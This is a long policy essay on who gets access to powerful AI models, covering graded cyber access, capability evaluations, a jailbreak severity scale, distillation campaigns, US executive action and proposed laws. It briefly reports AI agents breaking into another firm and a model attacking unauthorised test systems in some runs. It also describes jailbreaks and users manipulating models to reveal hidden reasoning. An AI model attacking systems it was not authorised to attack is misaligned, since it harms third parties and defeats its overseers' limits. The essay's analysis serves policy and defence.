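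The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, applied this idea to computer security in 2025. Its paper *Asymmetry by Design* proposes "differential access", which means giving defenders better AI tools than attackers can get. The paper recommends wide distribution for low-risk capabilities, controlled distribution that favours certain defenders for medium-risk ones, and denial by default for the riskiest. Even then, some defenders would get access so that they could prepare for attackers who obtain similar tools. Like many export controls, this strategy gains time, which helps little unless defenders use it to repair their software.

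Anthropic and OpenAI initially differed on how many defenders to admit. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to about 40 organisations, while OpenAI planned to admit thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of security teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). A small group is easier to monitor, but it leaves out more of the people who maintain the world's software. Anthropic's 12 launch partners in Project Glasswing included Microsoft, Google, Apple and Cisco, whose products are so widely used that fixing them protects almost everyone. Government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure seemed less involved, according to IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*.

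A Lawfare article argues that neither company had a concrete plan for turning access into better defences at the organisations that most need them. The criticism is fair, because a water company with no security staff can do little with a long list of flaws in its systems. OpenAI has since set up a separate group for defenders of critical infrastructure, but they still have to make the repairs themselves.

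By autumn the main American companies were all using some form of graded access. OpenAI released its Astra model widely in September but reserved the model's strongest hacking functions for a limited group of testers (Fried, 2026, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*). Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and in October Anthropic reorganised its verification programme into three tiers (Riley, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*).

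On 5 November, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained to find software flaws. It went first to a small number of approved customers because of concerns that it could "supercharge cyberattacks" in the wrong hands, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* (Shao, 2026). These customers belong to Daybreak Red, OpenAI's tier for people who test systems by attacking them. By default, their automated requests must come from approved networks.

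OpenAI also trained the model to attack only targets that its user has authorised. Riley describes a test based on the July incident in which the company's AI agents broke into another firm, Hugging Face. The model gets a difficult assignment near other systems that have deliberately been made easy to break into. OpenAI's previous cyber model attacked one of those systems in 5.51 per cent of runs. GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07 per cent of runs, and in none when it also had safety instructions.

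The nearest precedent for this training is the GPS receiver that stops working above a set speed and height. A receiver can measure both, but a model has to infer what the user has permission to attack. The test measures whether the model respects limits set by an honest user, but it doesn't cover users who lie about owning the target.

Companies also exclude customers by country and ownership. OpenAI's list of supported countries omits Russia and Belarus, and the company warns that it may suspend accounts used from unlisted countries. Okhodjaev notes that OpenAI tightened enforcement against users in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in mid-2024. Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese ownership also covers their subsidiaries abroad. These limits resemble BIS's country groups and its licence requirement for companies headquartered in China, but OpenAI and Anthropic wrote them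 into their own terms of service.

### A model in place of an expert

Anyone who wanted expert help with a weapon used to need a willing expert. Khan had to write to a former colleague in the Netherlands, and the Bucy panel thought the most effective way to transfer technology was to answer a buyer's questions over several years. A model can answer such questions at any hour, for thousands of people at once. An expert might refuse to help because of their career or conscience, but a developer has to train a model to refuse.

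Biologists have tested how useful such help is, with mixed results. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. Expert virologists, who could search the internet, averaged 22.1 per cent on questions chosen to suit their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts on the questions chosen for them.

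A model's knowledge doesn't necessarily make its user more capable, so other researchers tested people. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices who had only the internet. Those with models were about four times as accurate on biology problems done at a computer.

The effect was much smaller in laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus from its genetic code. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 5.2 per cent of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks,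 and the researchers estimated that using models multiplied success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

This pattern fits the history of nuclear weapons, where tacit knowledge mattered more for making parts than for designing them. But few people in either group finished, which makes a modest benefit hard to detect. Both studies of novices also used models that are now well out of date, so they provide little evidence of what a novice could do with a model from late 2026.

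Computer attacks don't require a laboratory. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) argues that most stages of an attack used to require skilled people, which limited how many attacks criminals could carry out, and that AI could remove that limit. Recent tests support the claim about skill. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off, broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated company network in all 12 runs. The institute put the median cost of a run at $168.

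No human hacker helped the model, so an attacker would have needed little more than money and access. Real companies may be harder targets, because the simulated network had no active defenders and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. An ordinary customer would also have to get past the safeguards, so the result measures the capability they restrict.

### Measuring a capability

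A BIS official can calculate a chip's total processing performance (TPP) from its specifications. Developers and governments have to test a model to find out whether it can break into a bank's computer systems, because nobody can work that out from its design. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) includes separate evaluations for "High" and "Critical" capabilities in biology, and others for "Critical" capabilities in cybersecurity. OpenAI rated both Astra and GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" in cybersecurity, the top rating in that area.

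Results from different tests are hard to compare. In early November, Riley reported that neither Astra nor GPT-6 Cyber had got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's set of challenges. Less than four weeks later, the British institute reported that the newer GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into a hardened network in every run. The newer model may be better at hacking, or the institute's network may have been easier to attack. Testers also disagree about the same models. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber was better than Astra at most hacking tasks, while Irregular, an AI security company, found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. Failed attacks are weaker evidence than successful ones, which prove that a model has an ability, because a failure may only mean that the testers haven't found the right approach.

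A government that worries about safeguards also needs to know how serious a particular jailbreak is. Software companies have long used a common scale for the severity of software flaws, but in June neither Anthropic nor the Commerce Department had anything similar for jailbreaks. Anthropic has since drafted one, the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors rate a jailbreak by adding up its scores on four criteria.

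| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools or weaker models can already do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works on a single flaw | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | The attacker needs skill and many attempts | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work | Anyone can find it online |

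If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have scored high because no other tool could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects it.

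This is foreign availability in a new form, and the closest precedent is the American law that limited the resolution of satellite images of Israel to what foreign companies sold. AI companies can check availability much more easily. In 2002 government auditors had to contact ten manufacturers to find out whether a computer existed, but today anyone with an account can put the same request to several models in an afternoon.

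The drawback is that standards can slip without anyone deciding to lower them. Once one company sells a model that finds a certain kind of flaw, a jailbreak that gets the same help from a competitor's model scores lower. Under the draft, Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 would apparently have scored CJS-0, because Anthropic found that weaker models could do everything the jailbreak revealed. The companies that drafted the scale sell or host AI models, so they have an interest in a scale that rarely calls for a recall. Assessors may raise a score if they think the formula underestimates the danger, and officials and companies would probably argue most about when to raise it.

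### Models that anyone can download

A provider's filters protect the public only while its model can do something that freely available models cannot. Many of the best Chinese models, including some in the Kimi, Qwen and DeepSeek families, have publicly available weights. Users can run these models on computers they control, where no provider checks requests, and can retrain them to remove safeguards.

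Foreign models can weaken a control without equaling the best American model. For example, Kimi K2.7 matched the jailbroken Fable 5 on the flaws in Amazon's report.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by four to 14 months from 2023 to 2025. If that lag still holds and also applies to hacking, a downloadable model as capable as Astra, which came out in September 2026, would appear between January and November 2027. This is only a rough projection, because the lag on general benchmarks may differ from the lag on a particular dangerous skill, and Chinese companies could stop publishing their best weights. Still, it suggests that defenders have months, probably not years, to use their early access.

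PGP is the closest precedent for the spread of published models, but PGP could run on an ordinary personal computer, while a leading AI model needs many expensive chips. Controls on chips can therefore still limit how much people use a model after its weights are public, though a single attacker may not need many chips.

Published weights also appeal to honest customers who fear losing access. Okhodjaev describes Chinese models as a hedge for institutions in Central Asia, because nobody abroad can switch off a model once it has been downloaded. He warns that users still depend on the developer for updates and have no independent way to check what the model was trained to do.

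### Copying a model by questioning it

A developer can also copy some of a strong model's abilities through distillation, which means training its own "student" model on the answers of the strong "teacher" model. Training adjusts the student to minimize the average of −log p, where p is the probability the student gives to each next word in the teacher's saved answers. The student gradually learns to answer as the teacher would.

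The Bucy panel thought that buyers could rarely learn how to make a product by taking it apart. That doesn't hold for a hosted model, because its answers are good training material for other models. The model's step-by-step reasoning is even more useful for training, so OpenAI hides it and shows users only a summary. To test the difference, OpenAI trained two copies of the same model, one on the full reasoning of an Astra-level teacher model and the other on the teacher's summaries and final answers. The copy trained on full reasoning generally did better in cybersecurity tests, according to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

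OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes users who, from early July 2026, manipulated conversations and got the company's models to reproduce hidden reasoning that it had meant to protect. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026) points out in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that it gave no hard evidence.

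In February, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* attributes over 13 million of them to MiniMax. The average is about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. A limit on heavy users would therefore miss many of these accounts, even though distillation takes a huge number of questions overall.

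Closing accounts doesn't stop the copying for long. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, and that one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed in unrelated requests to hide the copying. OpenAI has closed thousands of accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others. The company says it wants to make copying slower and more expensive, which is also a realistic aim for most export controls.

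In September the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory on distillation. The agencies say these companies use resellers known as "transfer stations" to get around geographic limits, and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. According to the advisory, Moonshot used "significant" data from Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. Fable 5 had first gone on sale only three months earlier, and Anthropic did not allow Chinese-owned companies to use it.

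The advisory has errors that call for some caution. It says that DeepSeek used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out. DeepSeek may have used them for later updates, but the dates are still wrong. Counts of exchanges also don't show how much of a Chinese model's ability came from copying. Fudan University (2026), a Chinese reply to the accusations, calls distillation a widely accepted industry technique, and the American agencies agree that it has legitimate uses. They object to companies breaking a provider's terms and evading its limits.

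OpenAI argues that distillation is also a safety problem, because the student model gains the teacher's abilities without its safeguards. This is probably true of general skills such as programming. The most dangerous skills should be harder to copy, since a distiller can't save an answer that the filters have blocked. But the two kinds of skill overlap, because a model that becomes much better at programming may also become better at finding flaws in software.

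The agencies recommend that companies watch for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits, share information about suspects, and subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers. Altered answers could spoil the copiers' training data, but a customer wrongly suspected of copying would pay for worse answers without knowing it. If the company simply refused to answer, the customer would at least know that something was wrong.

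### The case that little is new

Sceptics can find a precedent for almost every part of this system. Shevlane himself compares AI developers with DNA synthesis companies and with shops that sell alcohol, which also have to decide whom to serve. Banks check identities, satellite companies choose their customers, and the guards at India's Cray supercomputer controlled what scientists could run. On this view, access to a model is just another service with dangerous uses, and governments could regulate it much as they regulate the rest.

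The methods of controlling access to AI, such as government identification, approved users, activity logs and staged release, are largely familiar, so officials don't need to invent them. Deciding whether to grant access is harder than deciding whether to sell alcohol, for which a shop assistant only has to check the customer's age. An AI provider has to weigh the user, the request and the abilities of competing models, which may change within weeks, and no single document settles any of these.

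DNA screening is the best precedent, but the danger of synthetic DNA, unlike that of a model's capability, doesn't depend on what competitors sell. Graded access shares the main weakness of DNA screening, since someone who wants a dangerous answer needs only one capable model without a filter. A published model also remains available, whereas a careless DNA company can change its rules or close.

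## Who should decide who gets access, and under what rules?

OpenAI chooses which security teams may use GPT-6 Cyber, using criteria it wrote itself. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made a similar choice about every foreign user of Fable 5 and never published its criteria. A government could instead publish a control list, as it does for chips, or a legislature could pass a licensing law. The table compares these methods.

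| Method | Who sets the criteria? | Are they public? | How fast is it? | Who can appeal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company discretion | The company | Partly, in its terms of service | Minutes | A customer, to the company |
| Informal government request | Officials, case by case | Usually not | Hours or days | Nobody, but the company can refuse |
| Order to one company | Officials, under a broad law | Often not | Hours | The company, mainly to the department that issued the order |
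| Published control list | An export control agency | Yes | Days to years | Applicants, mainly to the agency |
| Licensing law | The legislature, then an agency | Yes, except for secret tests | Years to pass, then weeks or months for each decision | Whoever the law allows, usually in court |

Governments can publish rules quickly. BIS brought its November 2026 rule on rented chips into force three days after releasing it, although the American rule on intrusion software took more than eight years. But a published threshold can quickly become obsolete, as the computer limits of the 1990s did.

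An informal request, like the one that led Planet Labs to withhold images of Iran, is the hardest to challenge because the company that agrees to it has legally made its own decision. The United States has no published list or federal licensing law that covers hosted models, so access depends on the companies' own programmes, requests from officials and any further order like the one in June.

### Executive Order 14409

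President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models. He had been due to sign a more ambitious version on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after David Sacks raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. EY notes that several developers had already agreed in May to let Commerce's testing centre, CAISI, see new models before release.

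The order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) calls for a voluntary review. A developer can ask whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides after classified tests of the model's hacking abilities. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release to "other trusted partners". Officials help choose these partners, who get the model early so they can protect critical infrastructure.

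The 30 days cover only the government's access to the model. The order sets no limit on how long trusted partners may have it before the public does, so a company that followed every step could wait much longer than a month before releasing the model publicly. Because the tests concern hacking, a model that hacks poorly but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside the review.

Under section 3(c), nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, calls the action against Anthropic a "stark contradiction" of this promise. The action certainly reversed policy, but it can coexist in law with section 3(c), which limits only what the order itself authorises. Section 5(a) preserves the powers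 that agencies already have under statutes such as ECRA. Under section 5(c), the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer couldn't rely on it to sue if officials kept its model for 40 days.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the review may miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part or if the NSA draws its criteria too narrowly. Thirty days may also be too short to find the risks. Sensitive details about many companies' models would accumulate in federal computer systems, making those systems more attractive to hackers.

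### The staged release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. It showed officials the model's capabilities beforehand, and at their request it began with a small group of partners whose participation it had disclosed to the government. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced this as "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to go ahead.

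Neither the government nor OpenAI has published a standard that the model had to meet. The Center for American Progress argues that such requests amount to licensing when a company has just seen a competitor lose its best products. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the other side of American politics, had already reached much the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody knows what a company must do to get approval, and that even the administration doesn't seem to. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the result a "shadow AI policy".

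OpenAI could have refused and left the government to use its formal powers, which would at least have given a court an order to review. It presumably decided that a short delay would do it less harm than a dispute with the government. Most companies would probably decide the same, so officials can expect companies to comply without having to issue an order and justify it.

### The unpublished framework

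The executive order gave agencies until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August, a White House official confirmed that they had finished it but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it. The next day, officials reviewed it with staff from leading technology companies.

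Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* that the policy would exempt open-weight models, citing three unnamed people familiar with it. One practical reason is that these models were still less capable than the best American ones. Another is that Chinese developers would be unlikely to hand theirs to the NSA, so a review would mostly burden their American competitors. But nobody can recall published weights, so a review before release would matter more for an open model dangerous enough to cross the NSA's threshold than for a hosted one.

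By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was asking the White House to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The text was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out, including which models the framework covers.

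The government published a separate agreement, the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous capabilities, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duties. It deals with how companies supervise their models and leaves open who may use them.

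### What a court can review

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, most American agencies must usually consult the public before making a rule, and a court can overturn a decision that is "arbitrary" or "capricious", for example because the agency ignored evidence or treated similar cases differently. ECRA exempts export control decisions from most of this law. Anthropic's best objection to the June order was that competing models could do the same tasks and stayed on sale. Judges routinely hear that kind of argument about other agencies, but ECRA largely bars it for export controls.

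A company can still argue in court that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers under ECRA or violated the Constitution, but judges usually want a clear violation. It can also ask the head of BIS to reconsider, though in June that would have meant asking Kessler to overrule Lutnick, his superior. Kessler told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the decision. BIS normally consults the departments of Defense, State and Energy on licence applications, and they might have asked why the order covered Canadians.

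Just after Trump signed the executive order, Just Security published an argument that mandatory licensing of AI models would need a statutory basis, and that the courts would immediately stop any attempt without one. The Commerce Department claimed such a basis ten days later, and no court ruled on whether the claim was plausible.

Legion LegalTech sued and asked a judge in Washington to cancel the order, according to The Next Web. The company had a contract to use Fable 5 and was building the model into software for managing legal cases. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports Legion's argument that no existing export classification covers access to a model in the cloud. Legion also claims that the order went beyond ECRA, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Both arguments allege that the department exceeded its powers, so the exemption from ordinary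 review should not automatically defeat them.

No court appears to have ruled on the case. Because the order has been withdrawn, the government can argue that the case is moot, as it did in the *Progressive* case. Legion can reasonably reply that the dispute is still live, because Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls. In 2024 the Supreme Court let a man continue a lawsuit over the No Fly List even though the government had taken him off it, because officials had not shown that they wouldn't put him back for the same conduct. If judges dismiss cases like Legion's, the government could repeatedly restrict a model for a few weeks and withdraw each order before a court could rule on it.

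### Proposals for a law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for stronger government powers before the government used its existing ones. Two days before Lutnick's letter, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported his call for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and models that automate AI research.

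Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about what should happen when a model fails an evaluation. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) compares Anthropic's plan to aircraft testing, because the government could block or reverse a release. Under OpenAI's plan, published eight days earlier, the evaluator could not block a release. The institute points out that policymakers would still have to create most of what OpenAI's plan needs, including threshold definitions and organisations able to carry out the assessments.

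Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require developers to publish regular risk reports and have at least one qualified outsider publish a review of them. California and New York already require safety frameworks, but a company's report on itself is more useful if someone independent has checked it.

In November, Amodei (2026) proposed a broader law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, based on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall. He suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build its successor. This would also restrict access, since a company's own researchers couldn't use their newest model for some work. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay,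 calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Amodei wants a federal law to set a minimum and leave states free to go further in most areas.

The Center for American Progress is more concerned about abuse of power. It accepts that a president may need to restrict a dangerous model quickly, and that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate. But it wants Congress to make the power temporary and to require disclosure, access to the courts and perhaps a way for Congress to overrule the president. It argues that under the present system an administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee a new model before an election and deny it to the Democrats. That would be hard to reconcile with the executive order's stated purpose of protecting critical infrastructure, and it would also be hard to discover.

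Several bills before Congress deal with parts of the problem. The Center for American Progress describes the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, still a discussion draft in July, would require transparency, independent audits and security testing. According to Tech Policy Press, the AI Incident Reporting Act would require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders when it received a report of a serious incident. Congress had passed none of these by the end of November. Lotz expects the balance of power in Washington to shift soon and reports that calls for new restrictions are growing.

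### Speed and secrecy

The best argument for letting officials decide is that they can act in time. The Commerce Department restricted Fable 5 three days after it went on sale, while the Remote Access Security Act passed the House in January 2026 and was still pending in the Senate in November. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Officials who can impose restrictions overnight may also persuade a company to fix a problem just by threatening to use that power.

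The need to act quickly is a good reason to have an emergency power, but not to use it for every decision about access. Congress could let Commerce restrict a model immediately, but have the order expire after, say, 30 days unless officials published their reasons and a judge had a chance to hear the company. This rule would still have allowed an order that lasted as long as June's.

Officials also have reason to keep some tests secret. A developer who knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them, and an attacker could learn which abilities worry the NSA most. But officials could still disclose which models need a review and how to contest a decision. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the detailed tests classified while publishing a screen based on computing power or capability, so that developers would know whether the review applied to them. The executive order would allow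 this, since it classifies the benchmarking process but lets officials publish the rest of the framework.

### Would licensing favour large firms?

Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. Large companies can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than new competitors can. In October, Sacks had made a more specific complaint about a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations as a frontier model, and he warned that this threshold would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

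The arithmetic supports him on the threshold. An H200 chip can do at most about 10^15 calculations a second, so at 40 per cent of that speed it needs about seven million hours to do 10^25 calculations. If renting a chip costs $3 an hour, the total is about $21 million, which a well-funded start-up can raise. The price will fall as chips improve, so the threshold would cover more companies every year.

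Congress could fix this without abandoning the bill. California's law applies its strictest duties only to developers that have used more than 10^26 calculations to train a model and have annual revenue above $500 million. A revenue test protects start-ups, although it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. Capability tests would be more accurate, but somebody has to run them, and a developer can't be sure of the result before training the model.

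Sacks' objection that a law would favour big companies applies at least as well to the present arrangement. Stan argues that a secret framework benefits the large firms that have read it. A start-up can hire a lawyer to explain a published law, but not a document that only its competitors have seen. The objection is therefore a good reason to write a law carefully, but it does little to support using informal requests instead.

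Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Amodei proposed slowing the AI race while Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf supports regulation but questions whether the AI industry should regulate itself. Anthropic's commercial interest doesn't make its proposals wrong, but it is a reason for Congress to get advice on thresholds from people who don't work for a leading developer.

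Other opponents worry about competition with China. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) argues that limits on releases threaten to slow American innovation and help Chinese companies sell competing models. From 2023 to 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by seven months, so a 30-day review would equal about a seventh of that lead. Less time would be lost if officials tested a model while its developer was still testing it, and much more if they kept extending the review. Customers abroad may also care less about a month's delay than about losing a model without warning, which clear rules would make less likely.

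### Access for allies

Foreign governments have to deal with the American system but have no vote in it. CoCom's members could block one another's exports, and Washington had to bargain with them because they made many of the same goods. Today the United States can act alone to restrict an American company's hosted model. Allies can negotiate for access, as the EU did for its cybersecurity agency, but they have no formal way to appeal.

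The position of "trusted partners" is less settled than the phrase suggests. In the executive order, it means organisations that help protect critical infrastructure, and in June Lutnick applied it to a list of only American companies and agencies. At that month's G7 summit in Evian, France, leaders discussed access for trusted partners as a matter between countries. An ally could support that idea without knowing whether its own banks or hospitals would qualify.

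The framework may also delay or prevent foreign testing of new models. If officials treat Britain's AI Security Institute, which helped to test Fable 5, as one of the "other trusted partners", a developer that follows the executive order might have to wait until the NSA has finished before sharing a model with the institute. Conner asks whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments at all. Such a ban would be a considerable loss, because a foreign laboratory can catch mistakes that American testers miss and tell its own government about them.

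An agreement among allies could name the countries whose approved organisations get access by default, as the AI Diffusion Rule did for chips. It could also require notice before a cut-off, except in an emergency. Allies would probably have to do something in return, such as check who their users are and share reports of misuse. A future administration could still ignore the agreement unless Congress had written it into law.

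### China's controls on technology and specialists

China also restricts access to its own technology, partly under published laws. Its Export Control Law of 2020 covers goods, technology and services. Like the American deemed export rule, it can treat a transfer to a foreigner as an export even if the transfer happens inside the country. Article 48 lets the government retaliate against a country that abuses export controls in ways that endanger China's security or interests.

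A separate official catalogue lists technologies that Chinese companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. If a technology requires a licence, the exporter needs preliminary approval before starting serious negotiations with a buyer. In August 2020, while the first Trump administration was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, the Chinese government added to the catalogue technology for recommending content based on users' data, along with some AI technology for interactive interfaces. ByteDance then needed the Chinese government's permission to transfer TikTok's recommendation algorithm to a foreign buyer.

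China's treatment of its AI specialists is much less formal. The press reported in early 2025 that officials were advising leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets there. In December 2025 the American company Meta agreed to buy Manus, a developer of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved it to Singapore. Chinese officials reviewed the sale, reportedly stopped two of the founders from leaving China, and in April 2026 ordered the companies to undo the deal. A Chinese founder who moves a company abroad now has to guess whether officials will still regard its technology as Chinese, whereas a mechanic under Britain's ban on emigrating artisans at least knew in advance what he could not do.

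China already has something close to a licensing system for domestic AI services. Since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm if the service could influence public opinion. Regulators publish the rules and lists of approved services, so companies can find out what the government requires. But the assessment largely concerns political content, and the requirements include censorship.
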